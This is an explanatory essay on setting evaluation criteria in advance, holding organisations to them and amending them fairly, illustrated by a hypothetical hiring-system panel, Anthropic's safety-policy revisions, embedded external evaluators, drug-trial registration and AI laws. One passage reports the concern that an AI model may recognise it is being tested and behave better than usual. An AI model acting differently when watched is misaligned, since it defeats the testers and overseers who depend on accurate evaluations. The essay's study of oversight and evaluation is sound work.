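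This is a borderline case like the hiring panel's, but with much higher stakes. The estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, so nothing happens if the estimate alone decides. But if doubt counts against the developer, as it did for Claude Opus 4, the company should act as though it had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

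A larger study did not settle the question. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees, and most of its team judged that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also compared the latest year with the year before, which may not be the baseline in Anthropic's policy.

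Someone who wanted a particular answer could find a respectable analysis to support it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. To prevent people from picking the analysis that suited them, the policy would have had to specify the benchmarks, the models to include, the baseline years and how to treat uncertainty before anyone calculated the result. Some of those choices would probably have been poor, since nobody had measured such a thing before. But even a poor method, if fixed in advance, would have made it clear when the company had to act or explain itself.

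### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam faced a decision much closer to the hiring panel's with Smart Check, a model it built to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. In tests on old cases, the first version wrongly flagged migrants too often. The developers largely removed the difference by giving some training cases more weight than others. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city dropped the model after spending around half a million euros.

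Some of this came from criteria that Amsterdam had before the pilot. The city wanted a model that treated groups fairly, sent fewer people for investigation and chose them more accurately. It had already picked the caseworkers as the benchmark and checked for bias on old cases. So it had its aims and at least some of its metrics in advance, but it is much less clear that it had thresholds, such as how large a difference between groups would be too large, or how many fewer investigations would be enough.

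Amsterdam didn't need numeric thresholds, because the model missed all three aims. If the model had instead flagged 3% fewer people and been slightly unfair to women, the officials who had spent years on it would have had to decide after seeing the figures whether that was good enough. Amsterdam deserves credit for running a live pilot and accepting the result, but its decision doesn't show that aims without numbers are enough when officials are tempted to approve a model.

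Good results on old data also shouldn't be enough for deployment, because the pilot's correction for bias worked on past cases but failed on new ones. For the hiring system, the test plan should include a period in which the system assesses current applications while recruiters make all the decisions. Testers can then compare the system's assessments with the recruiters' decisions without harming anyone.

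### Who does the testing

Neither the developer nor the employer should decide whether the system passes, because the developer built it and the employer has promised faster hiring. Kim and colleagues distinguish between audit and assurance, two jobs an outsider can do. An audit examines a system's results, usually after deployment. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout the project and aims to improve the system. The hiring panel needs some of both. A tester who sees only the final scores can't tell whether the test applications leaked into the training data, but one who has helped improve the system for two years may be reluctant to fail it.

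Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Evaluators of frontier models used to examine mainly the finished product, but Apollo points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

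Two companies have begun to allow something like this. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include expertise and independence, and to be independent they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

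Outside evaluators' access varies widely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with limits on what it can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models and says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and pays for the computing, but Transluce takes no fee.

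NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who found the scopes of the assessments very narrow and noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That makes it harder for the team to learn about problems the company would rather not discuss. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

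### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator can know that a system fails but be unable to show the public why. Until recently, some evaluators could not be sure they would be allowed to publish at all. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR, though it neither did so nor removed anything. Under terms announced in October, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports but can still require certain redactions.

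Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a published assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk from its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. METR could say that this had happened and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know the published case is incomplete but have to trust METR about the rest. A second group of experts would be most useful in this situation, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

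OpenAI's terms add further limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of its agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

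Companies have good reason to keep some information secret, since details of how a model works could help competitors or criminals. For the hiring system, a reasonable compromise would let the employer remove applicants' personal data and the developer remove its code, but the published report would have to include every criterion, result, sample size and verdict. The panel should also be able to read the unredacted report in confidence.

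The scope of the access can also cause trouble. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI now considered the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

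Whoever is right, a dispute like this can leave an evaluator without a verdict, so the hiring panel has to decide beforehand what an inconclusive test means. If the system may go into use anyway, the developer can gain by giving testers too little access or information. Counting an inconclusive test as a failure gives the developer a strong reason to provide what testers need. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't enforce such a rule, because they publish reports while the companies decide what to release.

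## Making the commitment bind and changing it fairly

Suppose the hiring system fails its test in December because it wrongly rejects 14 of every 100 qualified applicants, when the limit is 10. The employer owns the servers, so it can switch the system on anyway. It can also ask the panel to reconsider the limit. The panel needs a way to hold the employer to the agreement and a fair way to change criteria that turn out to be wrong.

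### Why a sincere promise may not hold

The employer may be sincere in January, when the promise costs nothing, but by December keeping it means giving up savings of €600,000 a year. By then the employer has also had most of the benefit of promising, because applicants' groups stopped objecting and the developer took the limit seriously. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in 1977 to explain why governments abandon economic plans they announced in good faith.

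The employer may not even have to break its promise. If its board adopted the criteria by a vote, the board can vote again to change the threshold from 10 to 15, and then truthfully report that the system meets the employer's policy.

An employer with no scruples would keep its promise only if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the promise.

Suppose the system would save €1.8 million over three years, and there is a 60% chance that somebody finds out it failed the test. The penalty would then have to exceed €3 million. Most employers have some scruples, so a smaller penalty may be enough.

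### Four ways to tie the employer's hands

| Remedy | Who enforces it | How the employer can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria | Anyone who notices a breach | Put up with the criticism, or publish a new version |
| Give the decision to an outside body | That body | Replace its members, or withhold information |
| Write the criteria into a contract | The other party, in court | Persuade the other party to change the contract |
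| Put the criteria into law | A regulator or a court | Pay the fine, or exploit vague wording |

Publishing the criteria takes little effort, and the employer should do it whatever other measures it adopts. Publication is most effective with organisations that need a good reputation and have critics who read documents closely.

An outside body can do more to make the commitment bind, because it doesn't share the employer's reasons for changing its mind. This is why many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates. The hiring panel could appoint a tester whose written approval the employer needs before switching the system on. The employer shouldn't be able to dismiss the tester or cut the tester's budget until the decision is final.

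A contract between the employer and the software firm might state that the firm is paid nothing if the system fails, which would give the firm a strong reason to meet the criteria. But by December the employer and the firm may both want to go ahead, and they can change the contract whenever they agree. The panel, or a body acting for applicants, therefore has to be a party too. The employer could also deposit €3 million with a bank, which would pay it into a fund for rejected applicants if the employer used a system that had failed.

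Law is the hardest of the four to escape, though legislators are unlikely to pass a law about one employer's hiring system. But they can require employers in general to set criteria and keep to them.

### Switching outcomes in drug trials

Medical researchers have a long history of choosing the metric after seeing the results. Since 2005, leading journals have required them to register a trial publicly and list the outcomes they will measure before enrolling patients. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well this works in their COMPare project by checking every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against its original plan.

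Of the 67 trials COMPare checked, only 9 had reported their outcomes as planned or openly declared any changes. In the other 58, researchers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the changes. Some of the changes may have had innocent reasons, but a doctor reading the article couldn't have known that the outcomes had changed.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the 31 sent to them in total. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines under which authors should declare such changes.

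Publishing the plan allowed people to catch the changes, but hardly anyone checked systematically before COMPare, and the editors who could have demanded corrections often didn't. The hiring panel should therefore name someone to compare the final test report with the original criteria, line by line, before the employer can act on the report.

### When a regulator agrees the test in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers drug companies a firmer arrangement called a Special Protocol Assessment. A company submits its trial plan, including what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. The FDA can then agree in writing that the design is good enough to support an application for the drug's approval.

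Once the trial has begun, American law allows only two ways to change the agreement. The company and the FDA can agree to a change in writing, or the head of the FDA division that reviews the drug can decide that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective, has emerged since testing began. The division head must put that decision in writing and offer the company a meeting.

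In October 2013 the FDA used this second power to withdraw from an agreement with the drug company Amarin on a trial called ANCHOR. The trial tested whether Vascepa, a purified fish oil, lowered triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood) in people already taking statins. Vascepa lowered them by about a fifth compared with a placebo, which met Amarin's target. But the FDA cared about triglycerides mainly as a sign of the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and by then large trials of other drugs that lower triglycerides had failed to show that they protected patients on statins.

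Amarin had good reason to feel cheated. A later trial of 8,179 patients found that Vascepa reduced serious heart problems and strokes by 25%, and the FDA approved it for that purpose in 2019. Some researchers think the mineral oil in the placebo exaggerated the benefit. Even so, the FDA's decision probably delayed a useful treatment. Its doubts about the metric were still reasonable given the evidence available in 2013.

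The FDA changed its mind because of other trials, not because of ANCHOR's own results. The hiring panel could adopt the same distinction. The system's score of 14 would not be a reason to reconsider the metric, but a study at other companies would be a good one if it found that recruiters' opinions of who is "qualified" had almost no connection with who did the job well.

### A police threshold that went up and came down

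British police can search a national database of custody photographs for a suspect's face. The software scores each possible match and shows officers those above a threshold, so a higher threshold produces fewer but more reliable matches.

In December 2025, the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported on documents about how police had set that threshold. Police leaders learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

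The higher threshold meant that 420 fewer of every 1,000 searches produced a lead. The forces had a serious complaint, because some of the lost leads would have identified the right person. But the figure doesn't separate right matches from wrong ones, so nobody could use it to work out how much useful information the police had lost. Later tests by the National Physical Laboratory found that, at one setting, searches that should have found nobody still returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people.

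The forces noticed every day that the higher threshold gave them fewer leads, and they knew whom to complain to. Most of the people the software wrongly suggested as suspects would never have found out. If the council had needed the consent of someone representing those people, it would at least have had to explain why the extra leads were worth the extra errors.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

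Frontier developers' safety policies grew out of *if-then commitments*, which Holden Karnofsky explains in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay deployment or further development until it does. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, users must have no easy way to get that help, and terrorists must be very unlikely to be able to steal the model.

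Such commitments can appeal to people who disagree about whether or when the danger will come, because those who expect it soon think the commitment will bring safeguards soon, while those who think it will never come expect the developer to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests show a model getting close to the dangerous capability.

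Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. There was an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The company has revised the policy eight times since, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes it possible to follow what happened to the promise:

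| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | No longer names its tests in advance; tests at least every six months instead of three; adds a threshold for AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level early | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Looser |
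| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that AI must double the pace of progress, not just researchers' productivity | Looser than one reading of 3.0 |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
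| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI helps research but overall progress isn't speeding up; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

Some of these changes came shortly after Anthropic had missed a requirement or shortly before it first had to meet one. In its 2024 compliance review, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The new version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed testing. Version 2.2 relaxed a security standard and took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company first had to meet that standard. Anthropic argued that misuse by outsiders was a much bigger danger than theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but the company could have made the same argument a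 year earlier.

The timing of the change to the AI research threshold makes it harder to defend. Under version 2.2, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

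It isn't always obvious whether a change loosens a threshold. Before version 3.3, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Since then, it has had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is harder, but the weapon only has to be about as bad as COVID-19. A model could cross either version without crossing the other.

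### Why the company dropped the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that language. It also separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever its rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

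Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a post about the new version. The thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests didn't prove they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

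Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. But it couldn't make a convincing case to them while it was unsure whether it had crossed one. Governments moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had concluded that nobody could yet provide security against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined future safeguards that were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

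The old policy had also given the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, includes this incentive among the arguments for the change. The hiring panel avoids part of the problem by having an outside tester decide whether the system passes.

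Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to build better filters against dangerous requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. These benefits came from a promise that people took seriously.

### Whether it broke its word

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy. A clause in version 2 also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So on a strict reading, Anthropic used a power it had openly reserved.

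Critics reply that Anthropic's employees gave a very different impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. People decided whether to work for Anthropic, or stop criticising it, partly because of such assurances. Semafor reports that, after the change, a board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

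Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and dropping it was right, but that a company should still answer for a promise it should never have made. That seems fair, because a company that faces no consequences for abandoning an unwise promise has little reason to be careful about the next one.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They compare three things Anthropic could have done: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, and value the new risk reports, which cover some models that only the company's staff use. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that other companies may weaken their commitments too without disclosing as much.

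Public goals can still have some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months before the target date. But meeting a research goal early is easier than refusing to release a product, because nobody inside the company loses much when the goal is met.

The promise was vulnerable from the start because the company could rewrite it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, but the trust doesn't have to agree. The same two executives normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. They need approval from both the board and the trust only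 when the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own risk relatively small.

### Crossing the threshold anyway

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The policy counts expected progress because benchmark results show a faster trend only after the research that produced it is over. But outsiders can't check the decision, since Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts and didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant.

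The old policy, version 2.2, had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI development. Crossing it required at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing the model. Version 3.4 only recommends that level of security for the industry. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, logs of all its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. The two thresholds are not identical, and the old policy had its clause about rivals. Still, Anthropic withdrew the stricter requirement less than nine months before announcing that it had reached roughly the situation the requirement was written for.

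Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic then voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It calls this waiting period experimental.

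Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But the company chose the length of the delay and will decide when its security is good enough, so outsiders have no threshold to hold it to. On 2 December, its policy page still listed version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026), so the company had not written the new limits into its policy.

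Its chief executive takes a similar approach to the question of stopping AI development altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He believes that developers can build AI safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an if-then commitment that depends on a belief inside the company, so outsiders can't tell when its condition has been met. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers the November steps a move in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible.

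Anthropic may add firmer rules. It is preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI development and the release of dangerous models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Other developers' policies

OpenAI's first policy, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, sorted risks into four levels. The company could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version has two capability levels. A model with "high" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development too. An internal group of safety staff advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards,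 but it must first publicly acknowledge the change.

In its first policy, Google DeepMind promised to pause deployment or development, or add further precautions, if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards were ready. The policy didn't specify which safeguards went with which level. The September 2025 version recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these capabilities, the company must argue in writing that the risks are acceptable, and an internal governance body judges that argument.

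OpenAI kept a clearer link between a capability and its consequence than Anthropic did, while Google DeepMind leaves more to case-by-case judgment. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and neither company gives an outside body a veto.

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing, which does not commit them to taking it.

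The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and depend partly on how the researchers weighted the criteria. They also came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The comparison with 54% still shows that companies could promise much more without inventing anything new. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. When a company gives no reasons and keeps no list of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or just wants an easier rule.

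### What the laws require

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies set their own tiers of risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees not to go ahead with a model unless it judges the risks acceptable under its own framework. It can later loosen a tier, but it must give the European Commission's AI Office the framework and every update, along with an explanation of what changed and why.

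California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. To count as a catastrophe under the law, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law lets the companies decide which capabilities create too much risk of such an incident.

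A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than 18 hours. Unless there are many violations, the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Many frameworks are also so vague that it is unclear what counts as a violation, so one would be hard to prove.

The fine may not apply to a company's best-known promises. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has written a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so a journalist who finds a breach of the policy may not have found a breach of the law.

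New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawfare notes that both laws exempt smaller companies by applying only to those with more than $500 million in revenue, though some startups dispute that this frees them from the burden.

Congress was considering tougher rules in December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, that would each create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a company could no longer clear its own product by amending its own policy. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft,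 would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires a threshold for high-risk systems but, like the laws on frontier models, doesn't require a fair procedure for changing it, so the hiring panel has to write that procedure itself.

### An amendment rule for the panel

A complete ban on changes would be a mistake, because the panel will sometimes get things wrong. It might define "qualified" badly, or ask for a combination of results that no system can achieve. The following rule would let it correct such mistakes without letting the employer talk its way out of a failed test:

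1. **Grounds.** The panel may change a criterion if the criterion contains an error or is arithmetically impossible, if the law or the use of the system changes, or if new evidence from outside the system's own test shows that the metric doesn't measure the harm. Money already spent, delays and the system's own score are not grounds.
2. **Notice.** Whoever wants a change publishes the exact wording and the reason at least 30 days before the vote. The developer and the employer must also disclose any results they already have.
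3. **Consent.** A change needs seven of the nine votes, the same majority as the original list. A change that loosens protection for a particular group also needs the consent of the member who speaks for that group. The employer and the developer can propose changes but can't vote.
4. **No loosening after results.** Once anyone outside the developer has seen a result from the final test, the panel can't loosen a criterion for that version of the system.
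5. **Default.** The old criteria stay in force until the panel has approved new ones.

The panel needs a test for "loosening", because people can disguise it as clarification. The test is to apply the old and new wording to a range of possible results. If any result would fail under the old wording but pass under the new, the change counts as loosening, even if it is stricter in other ways. By this test, Anthropic's version 3.3 loosened its threshold for new weapons, because some models would have needed stronger safeguards before the change but not after it.

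The panel may tighten a criterion after the results are in, but only on the listed grounds and after hearing the developer. Otherwise, members who never wanted the system could keep tightening the criteria so that it never passes. If the system looks dangerous in a way that no criterion covers, the tester should be able to suspend it for 60 days while the panel decides what to do.

The developer will see its own results throughout the project, so it may ask for a looser limit before the final test because it already knows it will miss the current one. It must therefore disclose those results with its request. The panel can still agree if the limit is impossible to meet, but it will know whether the developer was on course to miss it when it asked.

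The ban on loosening limits will occasionally block a system that should be used. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 11% of qualified applicants against a limit of 10%, and the recruiters wrongly reject 12%. If 10,000 qualified people apply each year, waiting three months for an improved version and a fresh test leads to about 25 extra wrongful rejections. If the recruiters wrongly reject 20%, it leads to about 225. The panel could reduce that number by agreeing in January on a standing exception. For example, a system that narrowly misses one limit could be used for three months if a recruiter rereads every rejection.

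The amendment rule also needs protection from amendment. If five members could repeal it by a simple majority, they could remove the ban one day and loosen the limit the next. Changing the rule should take at least as many votes as changing a criterion, and no change to it should apply to a system whose testing has begun.

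## Agreeing common limits among competing developers

The hiring panel's limit protects the employer's applicants whatever other employers do. But when a frontier developer holds back a dangerous model, the public gains little if a competitor releases a similar one a few months later, and the careful developer may lose customers, staff and influence. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

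### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, are close to building AI systems too capable for either to monitor properly. Each can pause until monitoring improves, or keep going. The table shows invented scores for both developers under each outcome, with A's score first. Higher scores are better.

| | B stops | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A keeps going** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

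Both companies would rather stop together (a payoff of 3 each) than both continue (1 each). But if B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. So A continues whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Not every developer would score the outcomes like this. A company that is really afraid of the technology might score racing ahead alone at only 2, since its own model could be the one that causes a disaster. It would then want to stop if it thought B was more likely than not to stop too. Two companies like that only need to trust each other, which is a much easier problem. Outsiders can't easily tell these companies apart from the others, because both kinds benefit from sounding afraid.

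Stopping alone puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

### What a conditional commitment changes

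A can promise to stop for as long as B does, and to start again if B starts. If B believes this, it can no longer expect to get ahead while A is stopped. B then gets 3 if it stops and 1 if it doesn't, so it stops.

B could still cheat until A notices. Suppose the companies earn these scores every month and the limit is meant to last a year. B earns 36 by keeping to it. If A takes *d* months to notice, B earns 4 in each of those months and 1 in each of the rest:

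4*d* + (12 − *d*) > 36 only if *d* > 8.

On these numbers, A has eight months to catch B cheating. But a lead in AI may grow, because a better model helps to build the next one. If racing ahead alone is worth 10 a month instead of 4, B is better off cheating if it goes uncaught for even three months.

Two companies that agree on a limit need a metric both can measure and someone to check the results quickly. They also need a rule for companies that never signed, since a third developer can undermine the agreement without breaking any promise.

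An agreement to stop also needs a rule for when it takes effect. If each company promises to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep racing for years without breaking their word. Treaties avoid this by taking effect once enough states have ratified them. Requiring everyone to ratify is risky, though, because one state can then block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not come into force 30 years after it opened for signature.

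Rivals who agree to hold back a product may also break competition law, so they would probably want a government's approval first.

### The clauses about rivals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains conditional commitments of this kind about "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year.

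| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
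| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation that people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind, and Anthropic promises no delay there. The second promise also applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. If there are four and each has an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are is only 41%. Anthropic would then need strong evidence about all of them, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

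OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals lets the company relax its own safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and judge that looser safeguards don't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, and it promises to stay more protective than the rival.

Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI applies them to itself. A company that misjudges its rival's safeguards could lower its own, and the rival might do the same in response. A shared metric would make that mistake less likely.

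### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, competing developers made their first joint promise to define thresholds. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

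By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. That is a respectable result for a voluntary promise, and several of them might never have written one otherwise. But in the review described earlier, the twelve scored low on defining how much risk they would accept, which is close to what they had promised to do in Seoul.

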